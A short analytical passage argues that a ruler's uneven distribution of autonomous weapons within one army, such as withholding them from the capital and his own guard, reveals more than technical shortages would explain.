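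Differences within one army may be easier to observe. Technical problems and shortages would usually delay autonomous weapons in every unit, or limit them to the units that needed them most. These problems would not easily explain why a ruler gave working autonomous weapons to brigades at a distant front but kept them away from the capital and gave none to his own guard, which had first claim on equipment.
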